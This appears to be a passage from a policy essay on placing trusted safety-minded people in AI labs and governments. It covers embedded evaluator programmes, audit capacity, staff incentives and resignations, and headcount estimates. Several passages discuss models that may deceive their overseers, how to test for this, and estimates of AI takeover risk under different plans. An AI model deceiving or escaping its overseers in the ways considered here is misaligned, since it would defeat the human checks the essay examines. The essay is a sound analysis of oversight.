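In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought their access was nothing like an employee's. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages and only two groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

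OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It did agree to let Apollo explain publicly what Apollo could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the deal.

The two programmes are useful evidence for premise 3. The companies had made similar promises within hours or days of each other and had signed the same accord. Two months later, one had given a single team broad access and the other had given four teams narrow access. The wording of the commitments could not explain this difference, but many other things could, including what each company had to hide.

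### How much six people can read

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects that even Anthropic's arrangement is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he responds to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, who work permanently inside the largest banks. Those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Anthropic's arrangement covers six people, who will have as much to read as employees do because they have the same access, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up.

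About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform, so a team of six evaluators would have 5,000 each to monitor. Sampling helps: in Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for oral exams, 90 audits would almost certainly reveal a problem that affects 5% of the research. But if each audit took two people a week, the team would need 30 weeks, and Apollo's whole project lasts about 17. A problem that affected a quarter of the research would need only 17 audits, or about six weeks, so a small team can detect a widespread problem but will often miss a rarer one.

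### Who hears about a doubtful result

In the invented project on honest coding models, a manager wanted engineers to stop checking a model's reports because the model now reported 97% of its failures. Suppose an embedded evaluator reads the write-up on a Tuesday, six days before the engineers will stop checking, and notices that every test task was short.

She first has to come across the write-up. With access like METR's at Anthropic, she might find it herself, or an employee might send it to her. Under a narrower agreement, she might never learn of a project outside the training run she was assigned to.

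She would then tell the research team, which could run the test on longer jobs. If the team refuses, she needs someone senior to overrule it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. But the group mainly considers what safeguards a model needs before deployment. A plan to stop reading some internal reports might look too minor to reach it, and an outside evaluator has no vote in the group.

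Her next option is to publish. Anthropic's terms with METR would let her do so, with any redactions. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, she would need a formal statement from the company or independent proof to publish what she had learned about the manager's plan in conversation. If OpenAI refused to give a statement, she could report the refusal. Transluce could not publish the result if the model was for internal use only. In any of these cases, writing and clearing a report would probably take her past Monday.

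None of the reported terms gives her an official to call. If the news reached governments anyway, they would have these options:

| Who | What they could do | By Monday? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's managers | Keep the engineers checking, or order tests on long jobs | Yes |
| UK institute or CAISI | Test the model, if the lab agrees | Unlikely |
| European Commission | Demand documents and evaluate the model, if it is on the EU market | No |
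| Super Intelligence Force | Warn the president | Possibly |
| California's attorney general | Sue | No |

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low, partly on the basis of a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's small sample and the framing of its questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. A non-expert would have trouble making this kind of judgement, because the report's conclusion was plausible and came with data.

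METR published the review on 8 May, more than two months after the report's date, a delay that would use up nearly a fifth of a one-year window. METR also could not make Anthropic do anything, although a later review found the company's conclusion about low risk more convincing. An outside evaluator can improve the next safety report but is poorly placed to stop a decision a lab plans to carry out next week.

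### Rules instead of trusted people

If so much depends on an evaluator being clever, brave and on good terms with management, writing rules that don't rely on such a person might be a better priority than staffing. A law could require labs to give auditors full access, set out what a safety case must contain, and forbid the internal use of a model until an auditor has approved it. It would apply equally to every lab, whether or not the lab had a good head of alignment.

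OpenAI's recent history makes this objection hard to dismiss. The company fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. Whether or not the firings were fair, a plan that relies on trusted people inside a company fails if the company can remove them, whereas a legal right of access would remain after they were gone.

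Some groundwork for a system of rules exists. Illinois has an audit law. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the organisation AVERI in January 2026, and its founding framework defines four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this and some technical progress on confidential testing. In one arrangement, three researchers at Google DeepMind write, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A government could use something similar to test a model for dangerous abilities without giving the company the questions in advance.

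Nobody yet knows how to define a good evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts from both the companies and their evaluators. Alex Mallen, of Redwood Research, said it was very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks they are getting less accurate as systems become more complicated, especially when several agents work together.

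An AI auditor has no equivalent of the required capital ratio that a bank examiner can check. Under a rule requiring a lab to "demonstrate that the model is honest", she has to decide whether a 97% admission rate on short tasks is enough. If she isn't competent, the lab will pass, and its managers will be able to say that an independent auditor approved the model. That could be worse than having no audit, because people inside the lab who had doubts would find it harder to get others to listen.

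Rules reduce the need for people who will risk their jobs, but they increase the need for people who can tell good evidence from bad, and they move some of those people from labs to regulators and audit firms. Rules also give people with this skill more institutional authority. The evaluator in the example was right on Tuesday but had no power to act by Monday. If a law had required her approval, she could have withheld it.

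Cruder rules would take less expertise to enforce. A government could require every lab to wait two months between training a model and letting it do research, and an inspector with access to the logs could check compliance without understanding the research. The labs would complain about the delay, which would be unnecessary for most models.

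## What makes someone trusted, and whether it lasts inside a lab

An inspector who enforces a fixed waiting period only has to read a log. Most other decisions in the critical window need someone who understands the evidence and will act on it when colleagues would rather she didn't. A trusted person, in the sense that the staffing argument needs, has to pass three tests:

1. **Concern.** She thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and treats that as a reason to act at work.
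2. **Competence.** She can judge the particular matter in front of her.
3. **Cost.** She would probably do the right thing even if it cost her money, friends or her job.

An interviewer can ask about the first and examine the second. The third is very hard to observe until the occasion comes.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer who worries a great deal about AI has $3 million in vested shares of her employer and will receive another $1 million in shares only if she stays two more years. Resigning would cost her the $1 million. If she stays and wins an argument for a delay that lowers the company's value by 10%, she would lose $400,000, and she would lose more each time she won another such argument. Her vested shares make it easier for her to resign, but they also account for $300,000 of the loss from the first delay.

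Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is the clearest recent case of someone passing the third test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised OpenAI in the same post. Unfortunately, he proved his independence by leaving, which was too late to help anyone decide whether to appoint him.

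An employee can reduce the problem in advance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on automated alignment research, joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave and could afford to see the shares lose value. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a lab's safety team, treats equity as less of a worry where staff can sell it on a public market. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its staff may find it easier to reduce their stake. A lab that wanted independent advice from its head of alignment could also pay her in cash instead of shares.

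A researcher with excellent judgement who doesn't believe in catastrophic risk can safely check results but shouldn't decide how much checking is enough. He might be the best person in the lab to check whether an experiment supports its conclusion, because a sceptic will catch errors that worried colleagues are inclined to forgive. But his scepticism becomes a problem when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an honest model always passes some test, a deceptive one passes half the time, and the lab's new model passes. A reviewer who started out thinking there was a 20% chance of deception should now think 11%. If the sceptic started at 1%, he should now think 0.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the first is likely to ask for six more weeks of testing.

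A security chief with no view on alignment passes the second test for some matters and fails it for others. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024), 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. The security chief's habits may even help with alignment. She limits what new employees can access before she knows whether they are honest, and she could limit a model's access in the same way without having an opinion about its goals. But she can't tell whether a training method has removed deception, and a lab that asks her to approve one because everybody trusts her has misunderstood the reason for that trust.

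The last case is the easiest to miss. A well-known alignment researcher worries about catastrophe and would resign on principle, but over the past year he has got used to accepting whatever the AI agents report. He would do well in an interview and his publications are real, but he fails the second test because he no longer uses his competence. A lab could detect this by mixing a few flawed results into the genuine ones he is asked to approve, or by using the oral exams that Bodkin and colleagues propose. It would have to repeat these checks over time, because he would have passed them two years ago.

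### Trusted by whom?

Passing all three tests isn't enough to get someone a job. Management fills the posts, so anyone who holds one also needs management's trust, and may lose it by acting independently in the role. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR's investigators shows how fast that can happen, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

Even a perfectly calibrated head of alignment could lose credibility by raising reasonable concerns. Suppose she asks for a delay whenever she sees a 10% chance of a serious problem, which seems reasonable when the problem could be a catastrophe. After three delays, there is a 73% chance that she has found nothing, in which case her colleagues will remember three false alarms. She can protect her reputation by objecting less often, but she might then reach the critical window with plenty of influence and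 be in the habit of not using it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to pick their battles and notes that criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover when employees should stop building up influence and start using it.

Some labs tolerate a lot of open disagreement. When Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers backed him publicly and kept their jobs. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, as saying the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Before joining, Carlsmith negotiated terms under which Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely as long as he speaks only for himself. Tolerating a social media post is much easier for a company than accepting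 a delay, though, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens to someone who blocks a model.

A lab's chief executive also needs others' trust. A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei if he took Anthropic out of the race. The commenter believed that, as of November 2024, a trust separate from the shareholders controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not fire him directly. But shareholders with a large enough majority of the voting shares might be able to change the trust first.

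Earning management's trust can also make others trust a person less. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who used to work at a lab, especially if they still own part of it. The influence someone builds over five years inside a company may not transfer to the agency that regulates it.

### The case against taking the job

Some critics think safety-minded people shouldn't be in the labs at all. Remmelt Ellen makes this case most bluntly in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, arguing that safety work can't catch up with the complexity of the models other engineers scale up, while techniques for inspecting and aligning models help the company sell them. Ellen adds that managers can reassign a safety researcher to work she never agreed to do, and that long hours among people on the same pay are bad for her judgement.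 In Ellen's view, a visible safety team also helps the lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs", which is almost the opposite of the argument for staffing labs with safety-minded people. He thinks able and conscientious people make a reckless company look respectable, and that the public would notice the danger sooner without them. He asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising many of the lab jobs on its board, including some in engineering support or policy. 80,000 Hours took down one, and Benjamin, a staff member, replied that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

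There is some evidence for the point about reputation. After Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 to do much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become an important advantage in the competition for AI talent. If so, hiring a famous safety researcher may also help a lab hire people to build stronger models. Carlsmith responded by publishing the limits of his endorsement. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. His post won't reassure a careful reader, but most people who hear that a respected philosopher has joined Anthropic won't read it.

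Other people replied to Ellen that if a safety-minded applicant turns down the job, someone less concerned will take it. One commenter also argued for taking capabilities jobs, because colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's worries as part of the job but will listen to a worried engineer. 80,000 Hours finds the replacement argument weak, because a company's first choice will probably do the work better than its second, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. If the work is good, the same reasoning favours taking the job. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding roles that mainly speed up progress towards transformative AI, with exceptions for some alignment, governance and security jobs. It accepts that alignment research can also speed up the field, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made models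 both easier to control and much more useful.

If AI supplies most of the labour, as the first premise of the staffing argument holds, one more person running experiments adds little to either capabilities or safety, so she does less harm merely by working at a lab. Her results could still do harm. A method that makes coding agents report their failures would make tens of thousands of agents more useful for building the next model, whether or not the person who found it was on the safety team.

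Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has suggested a test for programmes that recruit and place people in AI safety. He asks whether a programme mostly puts people where incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, or where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is going on. He offers this as his best short version and doesn't claim it captures everything.

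The staffing argument does badly on Habryka's test because people who follow it would acquire institutional weight, a kind of personal power, at companies that pay them in equity. The six METR employees at Anthropic do much better. Accenture does worse than METR because of its business ties to Anthropic. But the posts with the best incentives tend to have the least authority. In the earlier example, the embedded evaluator had every reason to be accurate about the honesty result but no power to stop the manager by Monday. Habryka's test is good at predicting whose account of the evidence to believe, but a programme that used only this test would leave the decisions to people it had no role in choosing.

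### Do views change after joining?

Ellen's worry about judgement is partly an empirical claim. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes how the change might happen. People's views drift towards the middle of what they read and hear each day, and a typical colleague at a lab may be less frightened of future systems than a new recruit from the safety community. Equity and deference to senior staff could also make the recruit less worried. The drift may be too slow for anyone to notice. It could also make the recruit's views more accurate, if the lab's staff know something she didn't.

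Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This fits badly with the simple idea that pay and colleagues make people complacent, because senior staff have usually worked there longer and own more of the company. But some of the most senior people founded Anthropic because they were worried, and they may have started out more concerned than anyone they hired.

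Shaya Zarkesh's account suggests that people can stay just as worried while changing their minds about what to do. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes reasoning that starts from a sincere belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to act well. Keeping Anthropic ahead then seems altruistic, and compromises on safety that keep it ahead look justified too. This reasoning works only as long as the rivals are worse, so staff have a reason to go on thinking badly of them. A more charitable view of OpenAI would make staff less comfortable with their own work.

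Zarkesh had doubts while he was at Anthropic, but says he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. According to IT之家's report on the rest of the letter, *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he had once described the company's culture as a "hive mind" and now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman. Coxon similarly told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

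This kind of drift could do real damage in the critical window. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its base models predict text, which labs normally keep secret. Zarkesh considers this an important step towards a shared way of pacing development. Suppose OpenAI then proposes that no lab may improve on those figures by more than a set amount each year. A safety-minded person at Anthropic could object that the figures are a very rough guide to how dangerous a model is, since later training changes a great deal. Zarkesh agrees that they are. But the objection would also protect Anthropic's position, and she might not be able to tell which reason had moved her. She would still pass the test of concern and, as far as anyone could see, the other two.

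His letter is one man's testimony. If people's views move towards those of the people around them, as he describes, his would also have moved after he left, when he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. The letter can't show whether his views were more accurate before or after that. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Those are hard to reconcile with a staff that can no longer accept any competitive disadvantage.

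Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, was less specific. He wrote in his resignation letter, quoted by Global News, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

None of these accounts can separate the effects of equity, colleagues and learning more about the problem. A better test would survey people before they started at a lab and again a year later, and do the same for people who had turned down similar offers. The questions would have to cover rival companies as well as extinction, or the survey would miss the change Zarkesh describes. Comparing staff with large and small equity stakes would help to isolate the effect of equity.

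Carlsmith has supplied the first half of such a test, and anyone can complete it by asking him the same questions again. Before starting work, he wrote down that AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee seemed to be, and that he would plausibly push harder for regulation. His case is probably more favorable than most, because someone who publishes a baseline is more likely than most people to notice himself moving away from it. He also declined to promise that his views wouldn't change, since he might learn something.

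80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and staying in touch with people who share one's concerns. That would help with complacency, but it might not help with distrust of rivals if those friends share it.

### Staying or resigning

Someone who concludes that her lab is acting recklessly can leave, or stay and do what she can. A reader of Buck Shlegeris's scenario about ten concerned employees at a careless company asked whether fewer safety people should quit in protest. In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris said he usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on the person's skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, saying that so many people there would try to implement reasonable measures that one more makes much less difference.

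Another commenter thought he overestimated what such employees could do. The commenter said that few had left purely in protest, and that none of those few had seen staying as a viable option. A reply said it would have been viable for somebody willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and concentrate on implementing safety measures. The two sides may largely agree about the facts. A researcher may well be unable to get a decent share of the computing power for her own agenda, but she may be able to spend two years preparing a monitoring system that nobody asked for, if she is content with that work.

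They also disagreed about why people had left OpenAI in 2024. Shlegeris had the impression that most people who leave labs over caution find the work unpleasant and expect to do better research elsewhere. Someone else counted about six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. One former employee said that distrust of the leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but safety policies were not. If policies had been the reason, the former employee would first have checked what security measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections internally.

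Those departures had mixed results. Until May 2024, OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and it stopped after a public outcry. Leike took his skills to Anthropic, so the field kept them, but his move added to a concentration of safety people there that Carlsmith regards as a real concern. If Shlegeris is right about where one more person matters most, each such move takes someone from a lab that is short of safety people to one that isn't.

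The resignations of 2026 have been more about reaching the public, though Mrinank Sharma's was an exception. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had only wished to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet, and hadn't expected so many people to read his letter. Coxon did want readers, and *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew as the heads of the labs called for a slowdown. It is hard to say whether Coxon influenced those calls, because the Hugging Face break-in and others had already put the companies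 under pressure.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and doesn't seem to have held a post that could stop anything, so the company's safety effort lost little when he went. It would have lost far more if Hubinger had left. Readers could have dismissed Coxon as one disgruntled engineer if Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, hadn't confirmed much of what he said.

By November some staff were trying to warn the public without giving up their jobs or anonymity. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources, some of whom wanted new training to stop. Employees said they feared leaders would put profit ahead of safety. Anonymous sources keep whatever influence they have inside their labs, but readers can't tell how senior they are or what they have seen.

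Resigning seems worst when a person still has a decision to make. If the head of alignment in the invented case quits because she won't approve the new model, the lab can appoint someone who will, perhaps the same day. If she refuses to approve it and stays, management has to overrule or dismiss her, which would take longer and leave a record that an evaluator or a court could find. She still needs to be able and willing to lose the job, because otherwise she has very little to bargain with. 80,000 Hours' advice to "be ready to quit" is therefore compatible with Shlegeris's advice to stay.

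### The legitimacy objection

If the plan worked, people who pass all three tests would hold the important posts at every lab and in several governments. They would have a lot of influence over a technology that could affect everyone, and nobody would have voted for them. They might also know one another well. Carlsmith came to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, where his team's research included a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra now works at METR, which evaluates Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, which recommends some lab jobs to its readers, discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public. But an outsider could reasonably ask whether anyone in this circle would notice a mistake they were all making.

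Carlsmith accepts much of the objection as it applies to companies. He doesn't think a private business should be able to put everyone alive in such danger, and he supports efforts to prevent it. He also lists groupthink and dependence on a single point of failure among the dangers of having so many safety people at Anthropic, though he joined anyway. A shared background is a problem for human judges for the same reason that shared training data is a problem for AI judges. If the whole group has learned to distrust OpenAI, placing people from that group in three labs and a ministry would spread the distrust to all four.

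The usual reply is that somebody will hold these posts regardless. If a safety-minded person doesn't become head of alignment, the company hires someone who worries less, and the public still doesn't get to decide. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks leaving the posts alone would be more democratic. But it doesn't justify everything a trusted person might do in the post, and it closely resembles the reasoning Zarkesh came to distrust, in which a bad alternative excuses whatever one was going to do.

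How far to trust a small group with power also depends on whether its decisions can be undone. Someone who delays a model for six weeks does some harm, possibly a lot if the model would have done good, but the lab can still release it afterwards. Someone who decides what values an AI will have, or when to hand research over to it, may be making a choice that nobody can reverse. The case for giving a small group the first kind of power is much stronger, and a job can include that power without the second kind.

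A government official who thinks the president is wrong to put speed first can give him the evidence, argue with him or resign. But if she quietly stalls a policy that voters chose, she is substituting her judgement for theirs, even if she is right about AI. The third test therefore can't mean doing whatever reduces risk. In a ministry, acting well despite the personal consequences will often mean telling an elected superior something unwelcome and then accepting his decision, if it is lawful.

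Carlsmith says his old team at Open Philanthropy wanted a thoughtful reader who didn't trust its staff to be able to follow its reasoning about AI, and then either be persuaded or point out the error. People with power over a lab's decisions could answer part of the objection by meeting the same standard. They would write down why they approved or blocked a model and publish as much as security allows. Few outsiders would read all of it, just as Carlsmith's team expected few people to read its reports in full, but critics could check the parts they doubted.

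## How many people are needed

Premise 4 is that labs and governments will not fill the important posts well by default. This is more plausible the fewer trusted people there are for each post. Nobody has counted trusted people, partly because it is hard to know in advance who will act well when doing so requires personal sacrifice. But there are rough counts of everyone who works on AI safety, and a few published opinions about how many people would be enough.

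### The size of the field

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. He estimated a total of 400 for 2022. For each of more than a hundred organisations, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

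The total is probably too low. It only covers people at organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out professors who study alignment in ordinary computer science departments. Several readers also doubted the figures for the labs. McAleese gave Google DeepMind 30 technical safety researchers, but one reader thought the team had more than 40. Another noticed that each new version of the estimate had raised the numbers for earlier years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. McAleese replied that some of the increase came from a simpler method, which assumes that an organisation has always had its present staff and so overstates the numbers for early years.

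A better reason for doubt is that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses now have full-time AI safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. BlueDot is very unlikely to have taught nine-tenths of the field, so either the field is much larger than 1,100 people or BlueDot defines safety roles more broadly. Other errors make the count too high. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge institute where, by one staff member's guess, only about a quarter work on the risks of very advanced AI.

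The AI safety field is growing, but perhaps more slowly than the AI capabilities field. McAleese found that the number of technical safety researchers had grown by 21% a year, and a reader's comparison suggested 30% to 40% for people building more capable AI. At 21% and 35%, the number of safety researchers would double in less than four years, but their ratio to people working on capabilities would fall by about 10% a year.

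### Safety staff at each lab

The labs don't publish the size of their safety teams. When they declined to give the columnist Parmy Olson any figures, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees (Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, March 2026).

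Anthropic had 119 of the 373. The column gives no figures for the other three labs. *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three. That would leave about 50 for DeepMind, but it isn't clear where the split comes from. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low but wouldn't provide their own. Anthropic added that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

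McAleese had listed only 85 technical safety researchers at the same four labs, with none at xAI. Much of the difference is probably due to Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people who secure the models, people who try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Many of them do useful work but never have to judge whether a training method has removed deception.

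The 3.4% share is also less informative than the count of 373 safety staff, because the total of 11,000 employees includes everyone who sells the product. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open posts in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a lab with 1,000 employees, including 34 safety staff, hired 200 salespeople, the share working on safety would fall from 3.4% to 2.8% without any change in the research teams. The number of safety staff per hundred researchers would be more useful, but the labs would have to supply it.

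### Published views of need

McAleese thinks that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He points to the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. He got these numbers from ChatGPT with web search. He admits that the choice of comparison matters a lot, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

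In these comparisons, people did nearly all of the work. If AI does most of the work in alignment research, we can infer little from the three thousand geneticists about how many people a lab needs to direct and check that work.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, approaches the problem through political will. Despite the title, he describes five futures:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
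- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- **Plan D:** the company has little interest, but a small team inside it, on the scale of Shlegeris's ten, gets some computing power to reduce the risk.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody is trying, so the priority is to create political will.

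Greenblatt initially put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% by the time AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (2026), which he worked on. His estimate for Plan D was still about 45%. *AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

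Greenblatt's estimates compare whole situations, so the 30-point difference in takeover risk between Plans E and D doesn't mean that each of the ten people reduces the risk by three percentage points. A company that gives ten worried employees computing power probably also has managers who sometimes listen to them, and adding ten people to a company that ignores them would not turn Plan E into Plan D. Still, if his numbers are roughly right, the difference in risk between having nobody and having a small team is about as large as the difference between having a small team and having an international agreement, and hiring a small team is much easier than reaching an international agreement.

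Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the outcome depends mainly on people inside the companies. Plan D needs employees who can get useful work done on a small budget, while Plan C needs leaders who will give up months of their lead. Junior researchers can't make that decision for them, however many a company hires.

Shlegeris is the most direct about numbers, writing in *Ten people on the inside* that "ten is much better than zero". He wants every major developer to have at least some staff who would work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget. He also thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, which already has many. This implies that the number needed has to be estimated separately for each lab, but none of these writers shows how to do that. The three illustrative estimates below use invented inputs and are mainly useful for finding out which assumptions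 matter.

### An estimate by role

Suppose a lab needs trusted people for six functions: choosing research questions, checking results, dividing up computing power, maintaining security, approving models for internal use, and dealing with governments and outside evaluators. With three people for each function, one lab would need 18 and six labs would need 108, not counting anyone in government.

The important assumption is that each function needs three people. One person can do each job on an ordinary day, but people resign, get fired, fall ill or get overruled by the chief executive. If each person has a one-in-three chance of being unable to act when it matters, a lab with one person per function has only a 9% chance of having all six functions covered. With two people per function the chance is 49%, and with three it is 80%. These figures assume that people drop out independently, but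 often they don't. For example, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in the same month.

Finding 18 people per lab looks easy given the headcounts. The four labs in Olson's column would need 72 trusted people, about one in five of the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found. All 72 would have to be safety-minded, competent, willing to make personal sacrifices and in the right posts. Anthropic would need 18 of its 119 safety staff. But if xAI really has two or three, it can't assign even one person to each of the six functions.

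A shortage of people across the whole field is a weak argument for premise 4, which is more convincing as a claim about particular labs and about quality. The training organisations Kairos and Constellation expect about 2,000 people to do AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, which is more than McAleese's estimate of the entire field. But 80,000 Hours reports that even when safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, usually only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those people tend to get several offers. Employers find senior posts especially hard to fill, and the staffing argument is mostly about those.

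### An estimate by review load

The role estimate treats checking results as a job for three people, however much the AI produces. If a lab's agents produce R results a day, people check a fraction f of them, and each person can do r checks a day, the number of reviewers needed is

n = fR / r

A lab that produces 1,000 results a day and checks 5% of them needs 25 reviewers if each person can check two results a day. To check everything, it would need 500. Six such labs would need 150 reviewers to check 5% of their results and 3,000 to check them all. The larger number is nearly three times McAleese's figure for the whole field.

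A thousand results a day is a reasonable guess. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform, and if each finished one piece of work a month, they would produce about 1,000 a day. Most of these would not be safety research. If safety's share of the results matched its 6% share of Anthropic's computing power in one July week, there would be 60 safety results a day, and 30 people could check them all. The lab would need more reviewers if safety-minded staff persuaded it to give safety a larger share of its AI labour. If safety got half, there would be 500 safety results a day, and the lab would need 250 reviewers.

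Two checks a day may also be optimistic. A reviewer might manage that if she only reads the report and looks at the main experiment. If she has to rerun the experiments and try a few of her own, one result could easily take a week, and checking even 5% of 1,000 results a day would need 250 people instead of 25.

Random checks find common flaws more easily than rare ones. With 50 checks a day, the 25 reviewers have a 92% chance of catching a flaw that affects 5% of the results, but if only one result is disastrous, they have just a 5% chance of checking it. If the lab instead checks only the results it is about to rely on, and there are 20 of those a day, ten reviewers can cover them all.

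Somebody still has to pick out the 20, and important results don't always look important. In the invented project on honest coding models, the result mattered because a manager wanted engineers to stop reading reports, and a reviewer couldn't have learned that from the write-up. The estimate is therefore lowest for a lab whose reviewers know how everyone else plans to use the research, which is difficult in a company of several thousand people.

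### An estimate by spread

The first two estimates use the same number of people for each lab. In practice, safety staff are concentrated in a few labs, and nobody knows which lab will be ahead when the critical period begins.

In a simple model, a lab with n trusted people gets a benefit of n / (n + 10), where 0 means no improvement in its decisions and 1 means the largest improvement trusted people could make. Ten people provide half the possible benefit, and each further person adds less than the one before. Only the leading lab's decisions matter in this model, and six labs are equally likely to lead.

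Putting 60 people in one lab would give a benefit of 0.86 if that lab leads, but it has only a one-in-six chance of leading, so the expected benefit is 0.14. Putting ten people in each of the six labs gives a benefit of 0.50 whichever lab leads. If the lab with all 60 had a 50% chance of leading, the expected benefit would rise to 0.43. Putting everyone in one lab beats an even spread only if that lab's chance of leading exceeds 58%.

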